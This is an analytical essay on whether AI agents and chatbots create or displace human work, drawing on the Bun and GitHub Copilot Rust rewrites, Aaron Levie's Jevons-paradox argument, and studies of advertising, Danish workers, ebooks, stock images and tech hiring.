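GitHub publicly credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" with rewriting its Copilot runtime in Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because the engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs connect to the new software. The team replaced one component at a time over 128 pull requests, and GitHub kept publishing releases throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

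Both projects improved the product. GitHub measured speeds three to six times as high in the standard setup. Sumner lists 128 bugs that the new version of Bun fixes and 19 that the rewrite introduced, which the team then corrected. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

Bun's cost figures suggest that price was only part of what made the project possible. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely compares the $165,000 to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. At that rate, three engineers would have cost about $495,000 in salaries for a year, so the agents did the work for about a third of that, not counting Sumner's own time. A two-thirds saving is large, but it hardly seems enough to turn a project that Sumner "never would've done" into an obvious one.

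The time saved was much larger. A rewrite by hand would have meant a year without new features, bug fixes or security fixes, which Sumner considered unrealistic. The agents cut that to 11 days. Customers and managers care about delay as well as price, so measuring only how demand responds to price could miss some of the new work that faster tools create.

Both projects avoided the usual bottleneck in code review. Jovanović points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. The existing tests ran against each new part as it replaced the old one. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and two further agents looked for mistakes in each piece of code. Gergely thinks other teams could repeat Sumner's success if they have equally thorough tests, a motivated engineer who knows the program well and the money for the AI. Most new features have no old version to check against,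 so AI probably speeds up ordinary development less than it sped up these rewrites.

### New demand or faster delivery?

Sumner's account of Bun clearly describes latent demand. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to do nothing and keep fixing the same kinds of bugs forever. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise describes a rewrite that "wasn't affordable before agents". The rest of Toub's team kept adding features during the rewrite, so it did not simply displace other work. Toub concludes that agents made "an entire category of project feasible", in a passage that Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*.

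Both engineers are guessing about what would have happened otherwise, and both work for companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model before its release. Gergely notes that Anthropic charges customers more than the model costs to run, so the company paid less than $165,000 for the rewrite. An ordinary customer paying the full price might have decided differently. Companies also have little reason to publicise failed rewrites.

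Even if both projects were entirely new, they created little human work. By Sumner's estimate, a rewrite that would have taken three engineers a year took one engineer 11 days, about a hundredth of the labour. A company would need about a hundred such projects a year to keep three engineers busy. Sumner's team has since done more work on the new version, including security checks, but it should also spend less time on memory bugs, so the rewrite could reduce total hours in the long run.

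Other examples fall somewhere between new demand and faster delivery. According to Engineer's Codex, Shopify faced a difficult upgrade of the toolkit behind its mobile apps and decided instead to rebuild them separately for Apple and Android phones. The upgrade would have taken some of the same effort, but Shopify now has the lasting extra work of maintaining two sets of code instead of one. Asana and Airbnb used AI to move old tests to newer tools, a job both had long put off. They might have done it eventually, in which case AI only brought the work forward.

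The difference matters because a company can clear a backlog only once. Suppose it has 300 postponed tasks and adds 50 new ones a year. If agents let it finish 150 a year, the backlog shrinks by 100 a year and is gone after three years. From then on, the company has only 50 such tasks a year to do, a third of what it had been finishing. Researchers who studied the company in the first year would find a large increase in work and could easily mistake it for a permanent one.

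Engineer's Codex predicts that the number of tasks will grow, because teams can now run many more experiments, most of which will fail. Schmidt argues that companies run out of good ideas, which implies the opposite. Most of the available studies cover a year or less, which is too short to tell who is right.

### Why lines of code are a poor measure of work

Companies often describe the effect of AI by how much code it writes. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a project in which three engineers used Codex to produce about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests in five months. These figures don't measure how much the product is worth or how many people it would have taken to build it without Codex.

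The Bun rewrite added just over a million lines to a program that was meant to behave exactly as before. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner says that "absolutely none of it worked yet", and getting it to work took most of the remaining days. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) reports that agents at Uber helped delete over a million lines of outdated code and 16,000 switches for turning features on and off, which is useful work that would count as negative output if measured by net lines added.

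The share of code that AI writes isn't enough to tell whether total output has grown. Snap put its share at 65%. Suppose a developer now writes 350 lines a week by hand and an agent writes 650, which gives the same share. If the developer also wrote 350 lines before, the agent's code is all additional. If the developer used to write 1,000, the agent has replaced most of the developer's coding and total output hasn't changed. The first case fits the Jevons argument far better than the second.

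Activity records can also be misleading about human effort. During the Bun rewrite, agents fixed errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m., and the team was asleep for part of that time. As more developers leave agents running overnight, late commits will be an even less reliable sign of long hours.

### What would a good test measure?

A large company could learn much more by giving its teams better AI tools in random order and comparing the teams that have them with those still waiting. It would probably have to vary the model's quality or the usage budget, because METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI.

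Before the test began, each team would list the projects it expected to finish over the next two years and, separately, those it wanted but could not justify at their present cost. If teams with better tools completed many projects from the second list, that would be good evidence of latent demand. If they mostly finished the planned projects sooner, AI would have sped up delivery without adding to the work. Writing the lists in advance would avoid having to guess afterward which projects the teams would not otherwise have done.

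Researchers would also need to measure hours directly, for example by asking people at random times, including evenings, whether they were working. They would need to include reviewers, contractors and the colleagues who repair unfinished programs. For output, they could count finished changes still in use six months later. The test should run for at least two years, long enough for early enthusiasm to fade and for a backlog to run low.

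Random assignment within one company would still reveal little about the effect on jobs, because managers can move people between teams and usually set hiring budgets for the whole company. Studying that effect requires comparing companies, as Chen and Stratton did, but with a more precise count of engineers. Pay records would also help show whether people who work longer earn more.

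## Why might the expansion spread to marketing, sales and other functions?

Like engineers, marketing and legal teams have backlogs, such as campaigns they never ran and contracts nobody read closely. On 26 December 2025, Aaron Levie of Box published an essay arguing that AI will make this kind of work worth doing in every part of a company.

### Levie's argument

*Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (Levie, 2025) starts from the premise that companies leave useful work undone because labour is expensive. A small team has to choose between improving a web page, building a new product, answering customers and sorting out its finances. A large company can move people between projects, hire the best lawyers and try ideas that may fail. Every's *CEO Aaron Levie says AI agents expand work instead of eliminating it* reports that Levie thinks most companies do less work than would be economically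 useful.

The next premise is that AI lowers the cost of this work. Ordinary software already automated tasks that follow fixed rules. In the 1970s only the largest corporations had powerful accounting software, but by the 2000s any barbershop could use it over the internet. Levie expects AI agents to do the same for tasks that need some judgement, such as reviewing contracts, researching a market or planning an advertising campaign. He argues that managers calculating return on investment tend to focus on the return, when the bigger change is in how much they need to invest. For example, a campaign that would bring in $5,000 loses money if it takes $8,000 of staff time but makes money if it takes $1,000.

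Companies will therefore start projects they now skip. Levie imagines a ten-person services firm that never had its own software because building and maintaining an app would have taken several people. Now one employee can make a prototype in a few days. Levie expects demand for many kinds of work to grow 10-fold or 100-fold.

This creates more work for people only if agents still need them. Levie says they do, because someone has to supervise the agents, give them context and fit their output into a larger process. In Platformer's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job*, he also said that once AI has automated 90% of a job, the market's demands grow until that 90% is only half of the job. If a job used to take 100 hours, AI would at first leave 10 for a person. The job would then grow to one that would have taken 180 hours without AI, with 90 left for the person. On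 Levie's rough numbers, each job therefore ends up with slightly fewer human hours than it had before AI, so any increase in human work has to come from a larger number of jobs.

The essay ends with a prediction, which Willison quoted, that most AI use will go to work nobody does today. The prediction is about output and computing, and it could come true even if people work fewer hours.

Levie has a commercial interest in the argument. Box stores companies' documents and sells AI tools that work on them, including some for contract review. He told Platformer that people account for perhaps 90% of activity in business software today and that agents may account for 90% in about three years. Box would profit from the agents' extra activity whether or not its customers employed more people, though it also charges for each human user.

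### Marketing jobs since the 1970s

Levie's main historical evidence is marketing. He writes that a few hundred thousand Americans worked in public relations, graphics, advertising and similar jobs in the 1970s, and that the number is now in the low millions. He attributes this more than fivefold increase to better tools, which let small businesses advertise in ways that only car makers and other large companies once could. He says the figures are a rough estimate from an AI.

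Official statistics make the estimated fivefold increase plausible but don't confirm it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers leaflet *Jobs for Which Junior College, Technical Institute, or Other Specialized Training Is Usually Required* (1976) gives 64,000 commercial artists in 1974, and its *Occupational Projections and Training Data* (1979) gives 115,000 public relations workers in 1976. Kaplan Collection Agency's *Are Marketing Jobs Growing Faster Than the Rest of the U.S. Labor Market?* adds up government figures for a broad group of marketing jobs and gets 1.77 million in May 2025. A fivefold increase would require a 1970s total of about 350,000, which leaves some 170,000 for all other advertising and marketing workers. That is possible, but the old and new categories probably don't cover the same jobs.

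Total American employment also nearly doubled over the period. Relative to the workforce, a fivefold increase in marketing jobs is a little under threefold.

The growth was also uneven. FRED shows 99,000 full-time public relations specialists in 2000 and 105,000 in 2006, no more than in 1976, although word processors, email and the web had all arrived in between. The later series leaves out part-time and self-employed people, so it may hide some growth. Employment of market research analysts grew much more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Market Research Analysts* page for 2018 lists 681,900 of them and forecasts 139,200 more by 2028. The page for 2024 lists 941,700, a gain of almost 260,000 in six years.

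Better tools may explain some of this, since online advertising produces a lot of data for analysts to study. But the economy also grew, the internet gave companies a new place they had to be visible, and businesses had to respond to their competitors' marketing. Some people with marketing titles today might have had sales or management titles in 1976. If Levie's explanation is right, much of the growth should have come from small businesses that had no marketing staff before, or from agencies working for them, but national counts by occupation can't show whether it did.

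### Four ways the expansion could spread

Cheaper programming could reach other functions through internal tools. In *The Efficiency Paradox*, a reply to Levie, Osmani (2025) describes a custom dashboard that takes a week to build and makes one team 10% more efficient. For a team of five, that saves about half of one person's time, so the dashboard would make up for the week spent building it in about two weeks. A company that never built it probably had no developer to spare or doubted that the gain was real. AI helps with the shortage of developers, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the gain.

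Internal tools would create jobs mainly for engineers. Levie told Platformer that a project which once needed 30 or 50 engineers may now need 5 or 10, so drug companies, banks and manufacturers that could never compete with Google for talent can now take on such projects. He found Eli Lilly advertising for a "lab automation software adviser". A company that already employed engineers would need five or six times as many projects to keep them all busy, but a company with no engineers would add jobs by hiring its first ones.

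Coding agents can also do other office work, such as analysing accounts or researching customers. Before a business trip, Levie asked an agent to rank the top 50 companies in the region and find their heads of IT, which took 15 to 30 minutes. He then spent two hours emailing them, and wondered whether Box should employ someone to do this full time. Most of the new work was human, because the agent's short task led to a longer one for Levie. However, the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's software relied on thorough automatic tests, and there are no comparable tests for a list of sales prospects.

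If cheaper code leads to more products, companies also have more to market, sell and support. Osmani describes a three-person start-up that went from maintaining one product to four. This could create work in marketing even if marketing tools never improved. The effect depends on more code leading to more releases and on those releases attracting customers, since an app without users needs no support staff. Demirer and colleagues found both links to be weak.

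Finally, AI can speed up a function's own tasks. Box's *The Judge Group went from 6-hour to 60-minute contract reviews* describes a customer whose longest contracts used to take up to six hours to review and now take one. The company would have to review six times as many of those contracts to fill the same hours.

| Channel | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper internal software | More engineering jobs at banks, drug companies and manufacturers, and tools that staff still use a year later | Engineering jobs outside the software industry stay flat, or staff abandon the tools |
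| Coding agents in office work | Staff outside engineering take on tasks they never did before, and their total hours hold up | They use agents only for existing tasks, and hours or jobs fall |
| More products | Marketing, sales and support jobs grow after releases do, mostly at the companies that released more | Releases increase but spending on these functions doesn't |
| Cheaper tasks within the function | The number of campaigns or contract reviews grows faster than output per person | It grows more slowly, so human hours fall while output rises |

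The channels can work against each other. A company with more products might need more marketing but still need fewer marketers, because each one can run more campaigns.

### A legal team that works twice as fast

Levie told Every that if AI let Box's lawyers review contracts twice as fast, he would not halve the legal team. The team would answer customers sooner, sales would probably grow, and the company might hire more people.

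Suppose ten lawyers only review contracts, and each contract takes four hours. In a 40-hour week, they review 100. If AI cuts the time per contract to two hours, five lawyers can review the same 100. The company would need an eleventh lawyer only if it had more than 200 contracts a week.

Faster service alone would rarely produce that many. Suppose one customer in ten used to give up while waiting for the lawyers, and faster review keeps them all. The company now signs 111 contracts a week, which takes 222 hours, or fewer than six lawyers. Speed alone could double the number of contracts only if the company had been losing half of its potential deals to legal delays.

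The outlook is better for lawyers who spend only part of their time on review. If their other work, such as negotiation and advice, grows in proportion to the number of contracts, that number doesn't have to grow as much for the company to keep all ten lawyers.

| Share of lawyers' time spent on review before AI | Growth in contracts that keeps ten lawyers busy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% |
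| 25% | 14% |

If the other work doesn't grow with the number of contracts, the company needs to double its contracts in every case. A company that previously signed many contracts without proper review could also get the extra work from reviewing such contracts properly. That would be latent demand, and meeting it would not require new customers.

When an in-house legal team does more work, some of it may be work that outside law firms would otherwise have done. Spellbook, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes how Dropbox's legal team clears more contracts and keeps more work in-house.

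Other teams simply save money. Williams (2023) reports in *How AI helped Orangetheory's legal team complete a 6-month project* that the fitness company's lawyers used AI to review more than 1,000 agreements in half the expected time, and that the company counted the faster review as a cost saving. Williams also cites a KPMG study that found companies hire about six lawyers per $1 billion of revenue, or one for every $167 million. If each lawyer could do twice as much, a company would need another $333 million of revenue to justify hiring one more.

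Levie's conclusion can still hold for the company as a whole. If quicker contracts increase sales, Box may hire salespeople and support staff while its legal team stays the same size or shrinks. Anyone testing the claim has to decide in advance whether to count jobs in the legal department, across the company or in the legal profession.

### Slok's "Jevons employment effect"

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made a similar argument for whole professions. In a note of 28 April 2026, he defined the "Jevons employment effect" as what happens when professional work gets cheaper, the market for it expands, and the number of firms and workers in the field grows. Some of the new firms would be start-ups founded by recent graduates, who can use AI to compete with established companies.

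Slok's note infers more jobs from cheaper services without considering whether demand would rise by more than productivity. Slok writes that "when things get cheaper, demand goes up", but higher demand alone did not save jobs in farming. The note's chart of the employment effect is an illustration that isn't based on data. Two other charts show falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses, both of which have many possible causes.

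Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, questions whether much demand for legal memos and financial models is still unmet, and adds that young people starting companies is not evidence that law firms and accountants are hiring. Accounting software is another reason for caution. It eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the wider accounting industry grew, and the new jobs went to a smaller group of more highly trained accountants.

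Slok used the same history to support his case. In a May note for Apollo, he wrote that Excel made financial analysis cheap enough for many more businesses to use, and that the number of accountants rose. Both accounts can be right, because Slok counts accountants and Angelo also counts bookkeepers. Which account better describes AI depends on whether AI takes over part of a profession's work or nearly all of it.

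Slok (2026), in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, gives the example of medical scans, whose cost has fallen by 70%. Hospitals carry out many more of them, and employment and pay for radiologists have risen. If the saving came mostly from the machines rather than from radiologists' work, each additional scan still needed a doctor to interpret it, so demand for doctors grew. More software products could create work for marketers in a similar way. The example doesn't show what would happen if AI did most of the interpreting, which is closer to what Slok expects in law and consulting.

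Slok has also applied the idea to call centres, telling Fortune (2026) that "lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions". That is probably true, but the number of interactions is a measure of output, not employment. If AI handles most of them, companies can have more conversations with customers while employing fewer call-centre staff.

### Competition for attention

In marketing and sales, companies can cancel out each other's efforts. Customers have limited time to read advertisements and sales emails, so if every company sends ten times as many, each may get the same share of attention as before.

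Economists' standard model of a contest shows what this does to spending. Two companies compete for customers worth $100,000 in profit before marketing costs, and each wins a share equal to its share of all the messages sent. If a company sends x messages at a cost of c each and its rival sends y, it earns

100,000 × x/(x + y) − c·x.

Each company keeps adding messages until the next one would bring in no more than it costs. When both do this, each sends 25,000/c messages, where c is the cost of a message in dollars. If that cost falls from $10 to $1, each company sends 25,000 messages instead of 2,500 and still spends $25,000.

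Output rises tenfold, but neither company wins more customers. Demand for messages has an elasticity of exactly 1, so in Bessen's basic model, cheaper messages would neither create nor destroy jobs if people did all the work. But if AI writes the messages, the same $25,000 buys less human work. Customers may also start to ignore the messages, which would give the companies less to compete for and reduce their spending. Newport draws a similar lesson from email and the chat program Slack, which made communication easy and led to constant interruptions.

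The model fits companies that sell similar products to the same people, but it fits less well when marketing tells customers about something they would otherwise have missed. TBPN Digest's *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI* (2025) reports Levie's example of a small bakery that could never have afforded a designer and can now get a good web page from AI. The page may bring in people who didn't know there was a bakery nearby, though the bakery still hasn't hired a designer.

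Small businesses seem to want this kind of help. PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertising, reports that more than 4 million advertisers use Meta's generative AI tools. Their advertisements still compete for limited space, much of which platforms sell by auction, so the money saved on making advertisements may go toward higher prices for showing them. The platforms would then get much of the benefit.

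### More activity without more revenue

Companies can also use agents to produce work they don't need. Levie told Platformer that when everyone in a company can start agents, perhaps 70% of the resulting work will have no value, and nobody can tell in advance which 70%.

Projects that usually fail can still be profitable as a group if each one costs little. Suppose a company tries ten projects and three succeed, each worth $4,000. If each project costs $5,000, the company spends $50,000 to gain $12,000. If each costs $1,000, it spends $10,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. This supports Levie's point about the cost of investment, as long as the $1,000 includes the human time that follows. In his own research task, the agent worked for half an hour at most and he spent two hours emailing, so free AI would have made the evening's work only slightly cheaper.

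AI is becoming a significant expense. Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, reports that an index of total spending on language models has roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Levie suggested that AI might grow from about 1% to 10% of a company's spending in three years. If revenue doesn't grow to match, the money has to come from profits or from other budgets, including pay. The company would then be producing more with fewer people, even though its AI use clearly fit the Jevons paradox.

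### Why functions may differ

Demand for some work depends more on law or routine than on price. A household files one annual tax return however little it costs, and a company doesn't run payroll more often just because the process is faster. One objection in arachnemag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* is that demand is limited in tax preparation, legal document review and video editing. Document review seems the least certain of these examples, since a lawyer who can search ten times as many documents for the same money may well do so.

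According to PPC Land, advertising agencies want each account manager to handle 64 clients, up from an average of 35. Agencies would then need 83% more clients to keep the same number of account managers. The new clients might be small businesses that never used an agency, unless those businesses use Meta's tools directly.

Sales is more promising for a company that has not yet reached most of its potential customers. If a salesperson costs $200,000 a year and brings in $150,000 of profit before pay, the company won't hire one. If AI raises that profit to $250,000, the company will hire until the best prospects run out. Levie expects Box to have more sales representatives at the end of 2026 than at the start. But Box's competitors can make the same calculation, and they will be counting on some of the same customers.

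Levie expects the work in customer support to change more than the number of people doing it. TBPN Digest reports that Box planned to automate simple requests such as password resets and spend the savings on customer success managers, who contact customers before they have a problem. Levie expected many of the support staff to move into these jobs. Box would then have fewer support jobs, but the total number of people helping its customers might stay the same or even grow.

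## Is work outside software engineering expanding?

Levie expects AI to multiply the work companies do in marketing, customer support and other functions. Output has grown quickly in some fields outside engineering. Amazon, for example, now receives about three times as many new ebooks a month as before ChatGPT. There is much less evidence that people have more work. Danish employment records show no change in hours or earnings among workers who use AI chatbots, and large American technology companies have reduced hiring of marketers more than hiring of engineers.

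### Advertisements made with an AI partner

For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 Americans online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person had 40 minutes and worked with either another participant or an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only people could submit a finished ad. Ju and Aral assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

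People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people in human pairs. The study's totals imply just under six ads per person with an AI partner and just under four per person in human pairs. A human pair therefore made nearly eight ads, while one person with the agent made about a quarter fewer with half the human labour. Ju and Aral conclude that the agent partly substituted for a second person. The 50% may overstate what AI contributed, because the study had no group of people working alone, and they might also make more ads than people who have to agree on each one with a colleague.

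A separate group of 1,168 people rated the AI-assisted ads higher for text and lower for images. The text of the AI-assisted ads also varied less from ad to ad. Ju and Aral then paid to show about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025, where they got 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. The AI-assisted ads and the others performed about equally well, and the margin of error rules out a difference in click rate of more than about 6% in either direction.

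AI therefore let each person make more ads of about the same value. Marketers would get more work only if companies wanted over 50% more ads, and the experiment's costs suggest that many would not. Participants earned $9 each, so AI cut the labour cost of an ad from about $2.30 to $1.60, while a single click cost $7.53 on average. Professional marketers are paid more, but their employers also buy far more clicks. When a company spends most of a campaign's budget on showing the ads, making them more cheaply hardly changes the total cost. A company that kept making the same number of ads would need a third fewer hours of labour.

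A company could also use the extra ads to test more versions and keep the best. That works better when the versions differ, and the AI-assisted ads were less varied. But the experiment took place in October 2024, and newer models may produce better images and more variety.

### Specialists who can do each other's work

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day between May and July 2024 on real product problems from their own business units. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

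| Who wrote the proposal | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above roughly 64% of those by individuals without AI. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely changed the average. Pairs with AI wrote the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without it was small enough to be due to chance.

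Suppose a company has 20 people who work in pairs and write ten proposals a month. With AI, ten people working alone could write the same number at the same quality. Or all 20 could work alone and write 20 proposals, doubling output in the same hours. Total hours would rise only if the company wanted more than 20 proposals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked each person or pair for exactly one proposal, so their experiment can't show which option a company would choose.

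AI helped specialists work across functions. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the more technical proposals scored no better or worse than the others. People who rarely worked on new products gained about a third of a standard deviation from AI, whereas working with a colleague hardly helped them.

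This helps companies that have trouble coordinating two departments, but it also means specialists need each other less. It applies only to early proposals, since people still have to develop and test the product. People also remained useful for choosing between ideas. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI.

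Marketers and product managers can build software with coding agents, which could either add to engineers' work or replace it. Suppose a marketer makes a dashboard that would have taken an engineer four hours, and an engineer then spends two hours repairing it. Engineers save two hours if they would otherwise have built the dashboard, but have two more hours of work if nobody would have built it. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, engineers did spend time helping colleagues with unfinished AI-written programs. But counting the non-engineers who write code would not show which case is more common.

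### Hours and pay in Denmark

Experiments last an hour or a day, so they can't show what happens to someone's job. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) looked for longer-term effects by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their hours and earnings. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots could be especially useful. According to FlowingData (2025), these included marketing, IT support, teaching, accounting, software development and customer support.

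Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people in the same occupation who had not. Users earned more on average, but they already did before ChatGPT came out. Two years after its release, adoption had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The same was true of workplaces that had adopted chatbots. In their 2026 summary, Humlum and Vestergaard add that earnings did not change even for people who used chatbots every day or saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 98% said chatbots had not affected their pay.

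The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the average time saving at 3%. If users had worked 3% less as a result, the study would probably have detected it. Instead, 85% of them said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which probably means they produced somewhat more in the same hours, unless those tasks were worth very little. The study could have missed smaller effects, such as a 1.5% rise in pay if employers had passed half of the saving on to workers, which would be within the margin of error.

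Some of the other tasks were new. In workplaces without an AI policy, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and the share was about twice as high where employers actively supported chatbot use. Some of the new tasks involved drafting text or analysing data. Others arose from the use of AI, such as detecting homework that students had written with a chatbot, checking AI output for legal accuracy or writing rules for AI use. Checking essays for AI gives a teacher more work without increasing how much the school teaches.

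Employers strongly influenced who used the tools. In the survey, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and only 6% said it banned them. Chatbot use rose from 41% of workers where employers took no active steps to 93% where they combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot. Hours and earnings did not change even in the supportive workplaces, so low adoption doesn't explain the lack of change.

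Chatbot users changed occupation somewhat more often, and many of them went into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. People often change jobs to get a raise, so some of that growth would have happened without AI, but it is the study's clearest sign of higher pay. Too few people switched to affect average earnings.

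Humlum and Vestergaard's study could miss some of the extra work that the Jevons argument predicts. Official records may leave out unpaid work at lunch or in the evening, when Ranganathan and Ye saw most of the extra effort. Because the study compares users with non-users, it also would not detect an expansion that benefited both, such as a nationwide marketing boom. Humlum and Vestergaard updated the paper in 2026, but their records end in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could carry out whole tasks.

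### Three times as many books

Ebooks are a useful test because one person can write and publish one without a company, and Amazon records how much attention each one gets. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that the number of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. In some categories, such as travel, it grew more than fivefold.

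*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports the results of running AI-detection software on more than 50,000 of these books. The software detected almost no AI text up to 2022, but detected it in more than 60% of new books during 2025. At 300,000 new books a month, that leaves about 120,000 a month without AI text, roughly the monthly total in late 2022. So books containing AI text seem to account for nearly all of the growth.

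Readers ignored most of the new books. Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's use mainly by its number of reader ratings as of April 2026, adjusted for the book's age. Average use and average star ratings both fell. But because there were so many more books, the number with a modest readership grew. The 200th most popular new book in a category and month drew more readers than its equivalent had before AI, while the top 100 did not clearly improve.

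Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much readers gained from having the AI books to choose from. They measured this gain as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

| Year | New books containing AI text | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | less than 1% |
| 2024 | 45% | over 3% |
| 2025 | over half | about 7% |

A 7% gain is small for a market with three times as many new products, but the gain more than doubled in a year. The gap in use between AI books and other books also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. These trends are more encouraging than the evidence from app stores, where the number of new apps rose sharply but their total use did not. The newest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* still calls the gain modest.

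The low average quality is partly due to which authors use AI. Inexperienced authors and those whose earlier books had few readers were the most likely to adopt it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI books with other books by the same author, just over a third of the quality gap remained.

The increase in books doesn't show that people spend more hours writing. If AI cuts the time per book by more than two-thirds, three times as many books take fewer total hours. One service advertises a finished book in under 30 minutes. Authors who published before AI now release more books, and their output of books without AI has held steady. They have not been driven out of publishing so far, but the study doesn't measure their income, and they now compete with far more books for readers' time.

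### Stock images: more sales, fewer artists without AI

Companies and journalists buy stock images to illustrate advertisements and articles. In December 2022, one of the largest stock image marketplaces began to accept AI-generated images as long as artists labelled them. For legal reasons, it excluded AI images from some markets, such as images containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) estimates the effect of AI by comparing growth in the markets that allowed AI images with growth in those that did not. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) updates these estimates.

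| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers wanted many of the new images, unlike most of the new books and apps. They had more to choose from, and average quality rose by about 10%. Lower prices do not explain the extra sales, because the marketplace charges the same for every image and kept this policy when it began allowing AI. AI can therefore expand a market even if none of the cost saving is passed on as lower prices, a possibility that Bessen's model leaves out.

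The size of the increase is uncertain. Goldberg and Lam had put the growth in sales at 39% in 2025, less than half the newer figure. Buyers also pay for a subscription that includes a set number of images. If some used their allowance on AI images instead of images from the markets that banned AI, the comparison would exaggerate the growth.

The estimates imply that sales per active artist rose by about 24%, although each artist also produced about 60% more images. Artists get a third of the net price of each sale, so their average income from the site probably also rose. More than a quarter of the artists working without AI left or switched to using it. Sales by this group fell by about the same proportion, so those who remained sold about as much each as before.

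Artists who did not use AI fared better in markets for pictures of people than in other markets. These images need a signed release from the person shown, which may be harder to arrange for an AI-generated likeness. Demand for human work here may depend partly on this legal requirement, which could outlast any technical advantage people still have.

### Product managers, designers and recruiters

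Rachitsky's November 2026 report on technology companies showed engineering openings levelling off. Rachitsky also found that openings for product managers, who decide what a program should do and which features the team builds first, were at their highest in nearly four years. They had grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers.

This fits the low elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues estimated, since a team that finishes features faster has to decide more often what to build next.

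Hiring of product managers has been flat or falling for several years, though less so than hiring in the other main product roles. Product managers' share of hires across five such roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%, but the number hired could still have fallen. For example, if total hires in the five roles had dropped from 100 to 70, product manager hires would have fallen from 16 to about 15.

Rachitsky infers, as with engineers, that good candidates are harder to find. Slower hiring can also increase the number of openings by itself. A company that advertises one job a month and fills each in three months has three openings at any time. If each job takes six months to fill, the company has six openings, even though it still wants only one new person a month.

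Designers have done worse. Rachitsky reports that design is at a record low, even though more software should in principle need more design. AI tools can now produce a workable interface along with the code, so some teams may work without a designer. Companies that are short of money may also cut design before engineering, whether or not they use AI.

Openings for recruiters, by contrast, are at a record high. But they have risen from a low in 2023 and depend on plans to hire for other roles, so they are poor evidence that AI has expanded recruiting itself.

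### Marketing and sales jobs

At large technology companies, marketing hiring has fallen more than engineering hiring. *Marketing Hiring Down 36% At Big Tech, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports figures from the investment firm SignalFire. According to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), these companies hire 25% fewer people than in 2019, and engineers' share of hires has risen from 46% to 55%. Together, these figures imply that engineering hires have fallen by about 10% and all other hires by more than a third.

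This counts somewhat against the idea that companies with more products need more marketers, salespeople and support staff. Large technology companies were among the first to use coding agents widely, so the effect should appear there early. It hasn't so far, although the comparison starts as far back as 2019 and the fall includes the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

Taligence's *U.S. Marketing Hiring Recovers in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that marketing vacancies across the whole economy were 9.0% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, with signs of improvement for beginners too. Most American marketers work outside the big technology companies, so both trends can be real. The recovery fits Levie's prediction that small businesses will start to do more marketing, but a stronger economy could also explain it, and the vacancy figures don't show whether small businesses are the ones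 hiring.

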